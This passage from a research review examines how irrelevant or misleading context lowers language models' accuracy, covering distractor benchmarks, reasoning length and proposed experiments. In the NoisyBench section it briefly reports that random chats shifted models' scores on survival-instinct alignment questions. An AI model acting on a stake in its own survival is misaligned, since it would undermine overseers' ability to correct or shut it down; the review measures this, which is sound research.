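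Some of the extra harm in longer problems also comes from the scoring, because one wrong step fails the whole solution. Suppose distractors lower the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 80%. Accuracy then falls from 81% to 64% on two-step problems and from 59% to 33% on five-step problems. The relative drop grows from about a fifth to nearly a half, even though distractors have the same effect on each step.

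Newer models handle this kind of irrelevant content much better. *QMFOL* (2026) gave models logic puzzles with up to 20 extra rules that the solution does not need, using 576 puzzles for each number of extra rules.

| Model | No extra rules | 10 extra rules | 20 extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 79.0% | 76.6% |
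| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 60.9% | 54.7% |

The accuracy of the best two models barely changed, and later models from the same companies probably do at least as well on puzzles like these. But these puzzles are very easy for the top models, so a distractor could make them harder without causing many wrong answers.

In one case, GPT-5.4 failed a puzzle with no extra rules and solved it with five. *QMFOL* suggests that distractors can stimulate deeper thinking, but one changed answer could easily be chance.

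Some fairly small models can ignore even more irrelevant content. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to follow a chain of four deductions among many irrelevant rules. Most of the open models stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules, and at least five solved every problem with 128. DeepSeek-R1-14B's accuracy, though, fell to 65% with 64 rules.

One of the five models was GPT-OSS-20B, which lost 34 points on competition maths when Cheng and colleagues showed it a single wrong draft. The two tasks are very different, but the contrast suggests that the amount of irrelevant text matters less than what the text gives the model to work with.

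### Random documents and hard negatives

NoisyBench, the test by Lee and colleagues, compares unrelated text with hard negatives on a wider range of tasks. Its 11 datasets cover reasoning, questions about documents, software tool use, and alignment, which here includes social bias and a model's attitude to its own survival. The unrelated text includes random chats, which are real conversations between users and a chatbot. A language model wrote the hard negatives after seeing each question, and the researchers removed 2.7% of the data to exclude distractors that might help.

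The paper's harmonic means exaggerate the damage, as they did for the small Llama model. If a model scores 80 on two tests and a distractor cuts one score to 5, the ordinary average falls to 42.5 but the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/80 + 1/5), falls to 9.4. The table therefore gives relative drops recalculated from ordinary averages of the 11 scores.

| Model | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative | Hard negative, as published |
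|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 8% | 16% | 29% | 38% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8% | 17% | 26% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15% | 13% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 19% | 21% | 30% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14% | 15% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22% | 18% | 36% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25% | 23% | 45% | 81% |

Unrelated text lowered every model's average, and hard negatives lowered it further. For GPT-OSS-120B, though, a hard negative was only slightly worse than a random chat. The small Llama model still does worst, but by a much smaller margin than in the published figures.

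Any average hides how uneven the damage is. These are some of Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores:

| Dataset | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition maths | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA, graduate science questions | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| MultihopRAG, combining facts from documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| BBQ, social bias | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
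| Survival instinct | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| TauBench, serving shop customers with tools | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

On the maths problems, a hard negative did no more harm than a random document. It lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, which is little more than one problem in 30. On MultihopRAG it lowered accuracy by 51 points. This may be because a maths problem contains everything the solver needs, while a question about documents requires the model to rely on what it reads. If an invented document states a plausible wrong answer, the model may have no good way to tell which document to believe. Some of the lost accuracy would then come from trusting a false document, which differs somewhat from being distracted by an irrelevant one.

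That can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 shows nearly the opposite pattern. Hard negatives lowered its score by 35 points on AIME 2025 but by only 7 on MultihopRAG, where a random document lowered it by 29. We would need repeated runs to know how much of this difference between the models is stable.

Lee and colleagues also claim that random text alone is enough to undo a model's alignment training, but the bias-test results they cite as evidence come from hard negatives. Those lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. With a random document, the models scored 90.0 and 87.0. The survival questions support the claim better, since a random chat lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on them by 31 points.

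### Similar documents of the same length

Hard negatives often differ from random text in length as well as topic. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, tried to separate the two. They took 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents, either on a similar topic or chosen at random. The similar documents were real but did not contain the answer. The random ones came from other questions' sets of similar documents, so both groups had about the same number of pages.

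| Model | No extra documents | 2 similar | 2 random | 4 similar | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Similar documents did more harm than random ones in four of the six comparisons. The difference was statistically significant only for GPT-5-mini, with both amounts of text combined. Each figure comes from a single run. The similar documents also contained about 6–11% more text at the median, so length could explain part of this small effect. But a few of the random documents may have been on a similar topic by chance, which would make the effect look smaller.

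The drops here are at most about 6 points, compared with 51 for Gemini-2.5-Pro on MultihopRAG. The two tests use different models and questions, but the kind of hard negative probably matters too. A real report on a similar subject rarely gives a rival answer to the exact question, but a model that writes a distractor after seeing the question can easily produce one.

Gao and colleagues varied the mix of distractors while keeping the total length fixed. Each context, up to 128,000 tokens long, contained one passage with the answer, some passages on a similar topic, and either repeated filler or random Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell steeply as the share of similar passages rose from zero to 10%, then much more slowly. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, the rise to 10% caused 58% of the total loss in accuracy, compared with the 10% expected if every similar passage did equal harm.

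Competition for attention predicts this shape. In the attention heads that Gao and colleagues measured in Llama, one token from a similar passage drew as much weight as about 340 tokens of filler. Call the total weight of a context full of filler 1. Replacing a tenth of the filler with similar passages raises the total to

0.9 + 0.1 × 340 = 34.9,

so the evidence keeps only about 3% of its earlier share of attention, assuming that this share was small to begin with. Replacing the rest raises the total to 340, but there is little attention left to lose. Accuracy falls less abruptly than this, so models can apparently still find many answers after the evidence has lost most of its attention.

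### Similar text that is easy to tell apart

A distractor can closely resemble the problem and still be easy to ignore. Gupta, Liu and Zou tested this in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) with CogLoadBench, a set of short problems that each appear among others of the same type. They compared distractor problems on the same topic as the target problem with ones on a different topic, keeping the number fixed. Both kinds required different reasoning from the target.

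The table gives averages for five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

| Task | Distractors on another topic | Distractors on the same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a chain of named substances | 93.8% | 97.8% |
| Solve a maths word problem | 87.8% | 79.7% |
| Work out a rule from examples and apply it | 52.3% | 21.0% |

In the first task, Wesalu might turn into Wigaha, which turns into Huna, and so on for five steps. The model has to name what the chain ending in Sexefe started from. Other chains about rocks do no harm here, because none of them mentions Sexefe, so the model can use that invented name to find the right chain.

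The maths problems have no such unique name. In one of them, Julia starts with 195 scones, and the similar distractor is about Julia's cookies. The distractor has a related topic and a person already named in the problem, two features that did harm in GSM-IC. Because the topic and the name change together, it is impossible to tell which mattered more.

The 31-point drop on the last task is the most striking result, but I find it the least convincing. The model sees pairs such as "nevada: ho" and "las vegas: !ho", and should learn to put an exclamation mark before the second code. The prompt lists three possible rules: add an exclamation mark, add a hash sign or add brackets. When the distractors concern animals or colours, the topic shows which examples belong with a question about New York and Buffalo. When the distractors also pair places but follow another rule, little in the prompt seems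 to show which rule the question needs. A model that picked one of the three rules at random would get 33%, well above 21%. The same-topic distractors may therefore make the right answer unclear, in which case they are not strictly distractors.

A different part of CogLoadBench avoids this problem, because every condition contains the same sentences and therefore the same amount of irrelevant text. Models solved 89.5% of the maths problems when the lines were in their natural order, 76.3% when the lines were shuffled within each problem, and 55.1% when the lines of different problems were mixed together. Keeping the relevant lines together made them much easier for the models to use.

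Large amounts of ordinary irrelevant content also did some harm. Accuracy fell from 89% to 88% with nine other maths problems in the prompt, and to 75% with 49.

The researchers also tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on longer texts. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the reference answer. Adding 49 random passages from other contracts lowered the average score on questions about legal contracts from 74 to 48. Adding six random scientific papers lowered the average score on questions about a paper from 46 to 24. These drops are large, but the random text may not be entirely irrelevant, because many contracts contain the same standard clauses and a question about one paper's methods can fit another paper equally well.

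### A graduate economics exam

School maths is easy for current models, so a harder test is useful. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, wrote 60 graduate microeconomics problems and a second version of each with a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but does not change the solution. A typical problem has about 226 words, and the red herring adds about 37. Each of 38 models answered both versions five times with a request to explain its answer and five times without, which produced 45,402 scored answers.

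The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, from about 59% to 46%, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse with it, and the most affected model lost 27 points. The models that reason by default lost about as much as the others.

Akimitsu also reports a larger effect of 17.1 points. To get this figure, he leaves out the cases in which a model never solved a problem in ten attempts without the red herring, about a fifth of the total. The argument is that accuracy in these cases can't fall any further. But it can rise, and the averages imply that it did rise by roughly 5 points:

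0.8 × 17.1 − 0.2 × 5 ≈ 12.7,

which is close to the average of 12.6 for all the cases in this analysis. Some models had probably been unlucky in all ten clean attempts and later solved the problem in spite of the red herring. Leaving out the unlucky cases and keeping the lucky ones overstates the effect, as in the selection trap. Akimitsu sensibly treats 12.3 points as the main result.

With the red herring, the share of written explanations with correct reasoning fell from 58% to 46%, but the final answer still followed from the reasoning about as often as before. The models were therefore not just making a careless slip at the end. In economics, a solver often has to decide early what kind of situation the problem describes, such as whether a budget limits the consumer's choice. A misleading passage could cause a wrong decision at that point, and correct algebra would then lead to a wrong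 answer.

Models also rated the problems with a red herring as slightly easier on average than the clean versions, but the difference could be due to chance.

The study has no condition with unrelated text, so it can't show whether the red herrings do harm because they look relevant. Akimitsu shares the problems only with researchers who agree not to republish them, so that models don't train on them. This is a good precaution, but it makes it harder for readers to check whether the added passages are irrelevant.

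### People and irrelevant numbers

Some people also do worse when a problem contains information they don't need. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies from 1979, 1999 and 2002 that found significantly lower accuracy in some children and even some adults.

The kind of irrelevant information also seems to matter for people. Gupta and colleagues, in their background to CogLoadBench, describe a 2009 experiment by John Marsh and others in which people recalled words by category while hearing speech they were supposed to ignore. Speech with a related meaning disrupted their recall more than unrelated speech did. In a 1998 study by Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer, people remembered fewer of a lesson's main ideas and solved problems less well afterwards when the lesson included interesting but irrelevant details.

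These studies do not show whether people are more or less distractible than models, because the tasks are different. CogLoadBench has no human scores and leaves a matched human study for future work. The flanker task does allow a direct comparison, and people did far better on it than most of the small models that de Langis and colleagues tested. But ignoring the letters beside a target is much simpler than deciding whether a detail in a math problem, such as the size of some kiwis, affects the answer.

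Testing schoolchildren and adults on the kiwi problem, with and without its extra clause, would give a better baseline. Some children would probably subtract the five small kiwis, because school problems seldom include unneeded numbers and using every number usually works. Adults might make the same mistake if they assume nobody would mention the small kiwis without a reason.

### How the three explanations fare

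Competition for attention best explains the overall pattern. It predicts that random documents will cause some harm, that similar passages will cause more, and that the first few similar passages will cause most of it. It can also explain why similar chains of substances were harmless in CogLoadBench, since a unique name should give the right chain a high attention score. The shuffled problems are harder to explain this way, because they contained the same competing sentences as the ordered ones, yet models solved far fewer of them. Competition between words might depend on their order, but the models also had to work out which lines belonged together.

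Copying explains less than competition does. It can explain why the number 5 appears in an answer about kiwis, but not why the model subtracts it. In GSM-IC, the topic of the extra sentence also mattered much more than the size of its number, so the sentence's meaning seems to have affected whether the model used it.

The training view explains the subtraction well. When a school problem mentions that some of the fruit is different, the solver usually has to subtract those pieces. *GSM-Symbolic* reports a similar habit with the word "discount", which models tended to treat as an instruction to multiply regardless of context. The training view is much less able to explain why a random chat would lower scores on customer service or competition maths.

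One could test whether the harm comes from copying or from training by changing only the meaning of the clause. In half of the problems, five kiwis would be a bit smaller than average, and in the other half, Oliver would have picked five of them before lunch. The two clauses should do about equal harm if models mainly copy numbers, but the clause about size should do more if models have learned that certain descriptions call for subtraction.

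These tests give little support to the mental-set view, mostly because few of the distractors suggest a method that a model could get stuck on. A shoe size or a random document doesn't suggest any way to solve the problem, so a mental set can't explain why such text does harm. The red herrings in the economics exam and the rival rules in CogLoadBench might suggest a wrong approach, but neither test shows that models took their method from the distractor.

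One experiment in *GSM-Symbolic* comes closer to testing for a mental set. Before each GSM-NoOp problem, the prompt showed eight solved versions of the same question with different numbers and no extra clause. If models form a strong set from worked examples, these should have helped, because the method they demonstrate doesn't use the extra clause. They helped some weaker models a good deal, but the other models' scores stayed about the same, so any set the examples created in those models was too weak to stop the extra clause from doing harm.

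## Whether longer reasoning frees a model from a distractor

Reasoning models can reconsider their first idea before they answer, much as the chess Grand Masters soon moved on from the familiar mate. In some tests, this seems to help them get past a misleading detail. In others, they answer a trivial question correctly right away but get it wrong after thinking for longer.

### Medical questions that trigger a reflex

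Some of the best evidence for reasoning comes from mARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions that each suggest a familiar response that is wrong in that case. In one question, a patient who takes blood thinners becomes less alert. The familiar response is to order a head scan to look for bleeding in the brain. But this patient has anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain never forms. The intended reasoning is that this rules out a brain bleed, so the right answer is to obtain more clinical information.

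Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, gave the questions to five physicians and a range of models, and each model answered them 15 times. Models without reasoning training did poorly, as they had when some of the same researchers introduced the test in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 75% and the physicians 66%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians had two hours, or 72 seconds per question, while the reasoning models ran at their highest effort setting. Time pressure strengthens mental sets in people, so the physicians might have done better with more time.

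The paper also concludes that models can avoid the reflex where people are most prone to it, based on the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians got wrong. The physicians averaged 36% on these questions, while each of the five best models was reliably right on 55–70% of them. But selecting the questions this way capped the physicians' average at 40%, because at most two of the five could be right on any question.

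Luck alone could produce a set like this. If all 100 questions were equally hard and each physician had a 66% chance of answering each one correctly, there would be about 22 questions that at least three of the five missed, and the five would average 35% on those. The actual figures are close, at 20 questions and 36%. This is the same selection effect as with the models, so five new physicians might do about as well on these questions as on the other 80.

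mARC also can't show that longer reasoning made the difference. The reasoning models differ from the others in age and training, and none of them took the test at more than one effort setting. About half of the questions offer the option of seeking more information, which might favour a model that has simply learned to be cautious.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Switching reasoning on and off in one model is a better test, and the results conflict. In the *QMFOL* logic puzzles, adding 20 unneeded rules lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 13 points without reasoning and by less than 2 at the high setting. In Jang and colleagues' altered puzzles, reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 68% to 37%. The two tests use different kinds of distractor. A model that tries an unneeded rule can find that it doesn't help and drop it, whereas a famous puzzle leads the model to recall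 a whole solution, which longer reasoning gives it more room to justify.

The economics exam compares different models, but many more of them. Akimitsu sorted the 38 models by whether they reason by default.

| Models | Number | Clean | With red herring | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
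| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. The three groups did lose similar numbers of points, with differences well within the noise, but the models without a reasoning mode lost nearly twice as large a share of their clean accuracy. Their true drop could also be anywhere from about 3 points smaller to 8 points larger than that of the reasoning models, so a useful amount of protection remains possible.

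Each model answered the same problems with and without a request for an explanation. Akimitsu found that the request doubled the length of the answers from the five models without a reasoning mode. Across all 38 models, it raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the harm from the red herring, which lowered accuracy by 11.6 points without the request and 13.0 with it. Writing more seems to have helped the models with the economics but not with the distractor. However, some models may have settled on an answer before they began to explain it, in which case the explanation could not have changed it.

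The red herring also had almost no effect on how long the reasoning models reasoned, so they apparently did not detect an obstacle that required more work. With the red herring present, their answers varied slightly more from run to run, while models without a reasoning mode became slightly more consistent, often repeating a wrong answer. These differences are only 1 or 2 points on a 100-point scale, but they may mean that a reasoning model sometimes avoids a distractor that misleads a model without a reasoning mode every time.

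### Counting two pieces of fruit

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against longer reasoning. Test-time compute is the computation a model does while it answers, and inverse scaling means that accuracy falls as this computation increases. In the simplest questions, you have, for example, an apple and an orange, and the model has to say how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Between the description of the items and the final question, the researchers inserted one to five distractors. Some were statements about probabilities and quantities, such as a 46% chance that the items have certain weights. Others were Python code that suggested a more elaborate way to count.

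The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In one, they gave Claude and open-weight models a maximum number of tokens and OpenAI's models a low, medium or high setting. In the other, they let each model answer every question five times without a limit, then ranked the five answers by the length of their reasoning. The table gives the change in accuracy from the shortest reasoning to the longest.

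| Model | Numerical distractors, assigned length | Numerical distractors, ranked by length | Code distractors, assigned length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Near 100% → 85–90% | A similar fall | Near 100% → about 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear change | 70% → 30% with five distractors | No clear change |
| o3 | No clear change | A slight fall, but above 95% | An improvement |

Claude's reasoning often reached the simple answer and then returned to the distractors. Claude also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is sensible when all of it is relevant. o3 may have done better on the numerical distractors partly because it wrote less.

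Gema and colleagues found that distractors that gave the models nothing to calculate lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points, even with long reasoning. They tried sentences about cognitive biases, philosophical remarks about the nature of an apple, and a claim that most models agree the total is 4.

Longer reasoning also did no harm on GSM-IC, a set of school math problems that each contain an irrelevant sentence, even though the researchers used only its hardest distractors. But the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems, so this barely tested long reasoning.

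One older task in the study comes close to testing for a mental set, though it requires a model to abandon a repeated answer rather than a practised method. The model sees many algebra problems with the same answer, then a similar problem with a different answer. Most models were nearly perfect at every length of reasoning.

### Paradoxes that are not there

Gema and colleagues also disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One describes a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, but the question is how many rooms there are, and the answer is 1. Models often began by noting the resemblance to the birthday paradox, then did the calculations needed for the real paradox. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse when the researchers had them reason longer.

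Adding other mathematical puzzles as distractors tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3. If distractors only competed with the question for attention, adding more should have lowered accuracy. The paper suggests that the extra puzzles made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 was more likely to read the question as written. This is good evidence for the training view, because the harmful part of the prompt was its resemblance to something the models had learned in training. In these questions, a longer chain of reasoning gave the models more room to develop the solution they had learned.

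### Why ranking answers by length misleads

The most dramatic result in the counting test is DeepSeek R1's drop in accuracy from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer. The added length probably didn't cause the drop, since it disappeared when the researchers set the reasoning length themselves.

The simplest way to study length is to pool the answers to all questions and sort them by length. But hard questions take longer and produce more errors, so accuracy would fall with length even if longer reasoning always helped. Ranking the five answers to each question separately avoids this, because every rank then contains the same questions. However, a run may still be long because its reasoning has already gone wrong.

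Suppose that on every run a model has an 80% chance of solving the problem directly in about 1,000 tokens, and a 20% chance of getting lost, writing 3,000 tokens and answering wrongly. Nothing about the length causes the errors. Ranking five runs per question still gives this pattern:

| Rank by length | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% |
| Second | 99% |
| Third | 94% |
| Fourth | 74% |
| Longest | 33% |

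The longest answer is right only if none of the five runs got lost, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The model's overall accuracy is 80%, and cutting its reasoning short would not raise that accuracy.

Assigning the reasoning length solves this problem, because the researcher chooses it before the run starts, and doing so can reverse the result. On logic grid puzzles, Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and o4-mini all looked worse with longer reasoning when Gema and colleagues ranked the answers by reasoning length, but all three improved when the researchers assigned longer reasoning. The paper suggests that models are more prone to overthinking when the length isn't assigned. The same contrast would appear if confused runs tended to be longer.

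One weakness of assigning reasoning lengths is that a budget of 16,000 tokens for a question about two pieces of fruit suggests to the model that the question is hard. The researchers therefore tried a version that told models they did not need to use the whole budget. Claude Opus 4 then lost less accuracy to the code distractors, but all the Claude models still got worse with longer reasoning on questions with numerical distractors. At least some of the harm to the Claude models therefore seems to come from the longer reasoning itself.

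Lee and colleagues repeated the ranking analysis on their own benchmark, without assigned lengths. On clean problems, longer answers were less accurate on two datasets and more accurate on two others. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset and in every model they tested. They conclude that distractors turn extra reasoning into a disadvantage, but the hard negatives could equally have caused both the wrong answers and the extra length. The same two explanations fit their finding that distractors more similar to the question lead to longer reasoning and lower accuracy.

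The researchers decided which system to run, so their comparison of plain models with agents does not depend on sorting. The agents could plan over several steps, search for documents and use a calculator. They beat the plain models on clean problems but did worse than them with every kind of distractor. A longer process with tools can therefore make a model more vulnerable, though not necessarily because it thinks for longer. The agents also repeated searches based on the misleading text, which brought more irrelevant material into their context.

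### Irrelevant text that cuts reasoning short

Models tend to reason for longer when a distractor resembles the problem, but plainly irrelevant text can make them stop sooner. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before olympiad-level maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy without Shakespeare | Accuracy with it | Change in reasoning length |
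|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |

The models distinguished the plays from the problems. In one run, an older Qwen model's reasoning briefly raised the possibility that a maths problem came from *Coriolanus*, then dismissed it. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare with proofs of mathematical lemmas, the two models they tested lost about as much accuracy as they had with the plays. Sharing a general subject with the problems did not make the text more distracting, perhaps because the lemmas did not offer a rival answer.

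The extra text mostly shortened the reasoning that came after the model had found an answer. On an easier set of maths problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens without the extra text and 698 with it. The rest of its reasoning, where it would normally check that answer, fell from 2,624 tokens to 1,677. The chess players also stopped early, but they had already found a good move, while the models did less to check an answer that might be wrong.

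Rodionov and colleagues then showed that the extra text itself makes a model more likely to stop reasoning. They took nearly finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and had Qwen3-32B write them again. It ended its reasoning 21% of the time with no irrelevant text, and 46% of the time when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before the same reasoning. With the Shakespeare, it also wrote "wait" about half as often. The model became more confident too. In one comparison, it gave its highest confidence rating to 41% of the unfinished solutions without the irrelevant text, and to 85% of the same solutions with it.

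A model can reason much less and lose little accuracy. The paper's largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, came when Gemini 3 Flash answered graduate science questions after an unrelated exchange, and its accuracy fell by only about 1 point. On the same questions, the Shakespeare distractor shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by 66% and lowered its accuracy by 21 points. Presumably Gemini had been using most of its extra tokens to check answers that were already right.

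### Forcing a second look

If the distractor does harm by making the model stop reasoning early, then making it continue should undo the harm. Rodionov and colleagues took the maths solutions the model had written with Shakespeare's plays in its context, added a sentence telling it to check everything again, and let it continue. They did this both with the plays still in the context and after removing them.

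| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, no extra check | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Extra check, Shakespeare still there | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Extra check, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| No Shakespeare at any point | 72.7% | 74.5% |

With the plays still in the context, another check recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy Gemma lost and a tenth of what Qwen lost. Removing the plays helped Gemma much more, but Qwen remained 5 points below its clean accuracy. Qwen's gains amount to only three to six of the 400 problems and could easily be chance.

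These results come closer than any others to showing whether longer reasoning frees a model from a distractor, but the researchers did not add the same check to reasoning written without Shakespeare. If the check also raised the score by a point there, it would be helping with maths in general rather than remedying distraction.

A training experiment in the same paper suggests that shorter reasoning is not the main reason accuracy falls. The researchers trained a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on problems surrounded by irrelevant text, paired with reasoning of normal length. Before this training, 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation shortened its reasoning by 40% and lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 89.1%. Afterwards, the same kind of text shortened its reasoning by only 9%, but accuracy still fell by about as much, from 96.1% to 89.8%.

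### Beliefs that survive more thinking

Extra reasoning can only help if a model uses it to revise its answer. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests this indirectly with 125 interactive visual puzzles, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. After each click or drag, the model sees a new screenshot and can correct itself. People solved 94% of the puzzles. Among models released this autumn, GPT-6 Astra solved 74%, Claude Opus 5.5 65% and Gemini 4 Argon 58%.

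Most failures by the strongest models began with a misread screenshot, even when the screenshot showed the result of the model's own action. Open-weight models rarely corrected an early wrong belief as they reasoned, and instead made up evidence for it. Stronger models spent a larger share of their reasoning on the hard puzzles than weaker ones did, though they did not reason more overall.

Ding and colleagues did not insert distractors, so their puzzles can't show how much a misleading passage hurts the newest models' performance. A model that is poor at correcting misread images is not necessarily poor at rejecting misleading text. In Cheng and colleagues' study of contextual drag, wrong drafts barely affected GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are both older models.

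### Repaired and spoiled answers

Much of the conflict disappears when one considers how often the model was right before it kept thinking. Let a be the accuracy of its early answers, f the chance that further reasoning fixes a wrong one, and s the chance that it spoils a right one. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a) × f − a × s.

Take a model with f = 50% and s = 12%. If its early answers to questions about fruit are 99% right, further reasoning lowers its accuracy by about 11 points, because there is almost nothing left to fix. If a medical reflex makes its early answers only 40% right, the same further reasoning raises accuracy by about 25 points. With these values, thinking longer helps whenever early accuracy is below

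f / (f + s) = 81%

and hurts when it is higher. A model could therefore gain on questions like those in mARC and lose on the counting task without reasoning any differently.

A distractor can change how often longer reasoning fixes a wrong early answer (f) and how often it spoils a right one (s). On ordinary school arithmetic, early answers are also nearly all right, yet longer reasoning does little harm, so s must be close to zero there. Numbers that look as if they belong in a calculation seem to raise s, while remarks about the nature of an apple do not. The Shakespeare distractor may mainly lower f by ending the model's checks early. That would do more harm on harder problems, where more early answers need fixing, and Rodionov and colleagues found most of the loss on problems of medium and high difficulty.

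Famous puzzles seem to greatly increase s, the share of otherwise correct answers that reasoning makes wrong. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered puzzles fell from 68% to 37%, so s must have been at least 46%, even if reasoning corrected none of the other answers. High early accuracy alone can't explain a fall that large.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would give the same model the same problems with and without a distractor, at two or more assigned lengths of reasoning. With c for clean accuracy and d for accuracy with the distractor, as before, the protection from longer reasoning is

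(c − d at the short length) − (c − d at the long length).

A positive number means that longer reasoning shrinks the harm. Higher accuracy at the long length doesn't show this by itself, since longer reasoning can help equally with and without the distractor, as the request for an explanation did in the economics exam. The problems should be moderately hard at both lengths, because a model near 100% has little room to show a change. The researchers would have to choose them using separate clean runs to avoid the selection trap.

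The test would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting 5 points of protection when accuracy is around 70%, each of the four conditions needs about

32 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 2,700

independent problems. Using the same problems in all four conditions reduces that number, and a program that generates problems, like the one behind GSM-DC, could supply them cheaply.

Researchers should set the length of the reasoning by interrupting it at points chosen in advance and asking for an answer, rather than by telling the model how hard to think. They could then let each run continue from the same point and count how many answers change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. The distractors should include unrelated text, text that prompts a calculation and text that suggests a complete method, since existing results differ so much between these kinds.

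At each interruption, researchers could also move the unfinished reasoning into a new context, removing the distractor if it was present and adding it if it was absent. If the distractor lowers accuracy by competing for attention, accuracy should recover soon after the distractor is removed. If the model has taken a method from the distractor, accuracy should stay low while the model continues the same reasoning, and the model would have to start again to recover.

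## Whether the methods that break human set work on models

Most methods that help people break a mental set have a rough equivalent for language models. A user can warn a model, have it start again, restate the problem or show it different examples. The three explanations predict different results. If models copy from their context, a warning should help little, because the harmful words are still there, and removing those words should help a lot. If the failure is a trained habit, removing text can't help, but describing the problem differently might. If models have something like a mental set, they should respond to much the same remedies as people.

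### Warnings

Luchins's "Don't be blind" has a close counterpart in an instruction that Shi and colleagues tested on GSM-IC, the school maths problems with an added irrelevant sentence. Telling Codex at the start of the prompt to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Codex solved 95% of the original problems, so the warning recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the added sentences. A general instruction to solve school maths problems made no significant difference, so the gain seems to come from mentioning irrelevant information. The warning did little harm on ordinary problems, where accuracy went from 60.3% to 58.8% on one set and from 77.6% to 78.7% on another.

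The benefit was smaller when the prompt had no worked example. Codex then got 29.0% right without the warning and 30.5% with it.

Lee and colleagues had less success with prompting on NoisyBench. They tested three models with three kinds of distractor, and the published average rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four. But their prompt was a format for finding and using information in a large collection of documents, not a simple warning, so the result doesn't contradict the one from GSM-IC.

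Cheng and colleagues used a much stronger warning, labelling the wrong draft "INCORRECT" several times in the prompt and telling the model not to copy its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on HMMT 2025, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Model | HMMT, no draft | HMMT, wrong draft | HMMT, labelled draft | MMLU, no draft | MMLU, wrong draft | MMLU, labelled draft |
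|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 40.0 | 67.6 | 42.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 58.9 | 22.7 | 50.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 67.2 | 32.7 | 80.3 |
| Nemotron-7B | 63.1 | 54.2 | 59.2 | 56.5 | 23.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 70.6 | 40.5 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.3 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 61.7 | 27.8 | 66.1 |

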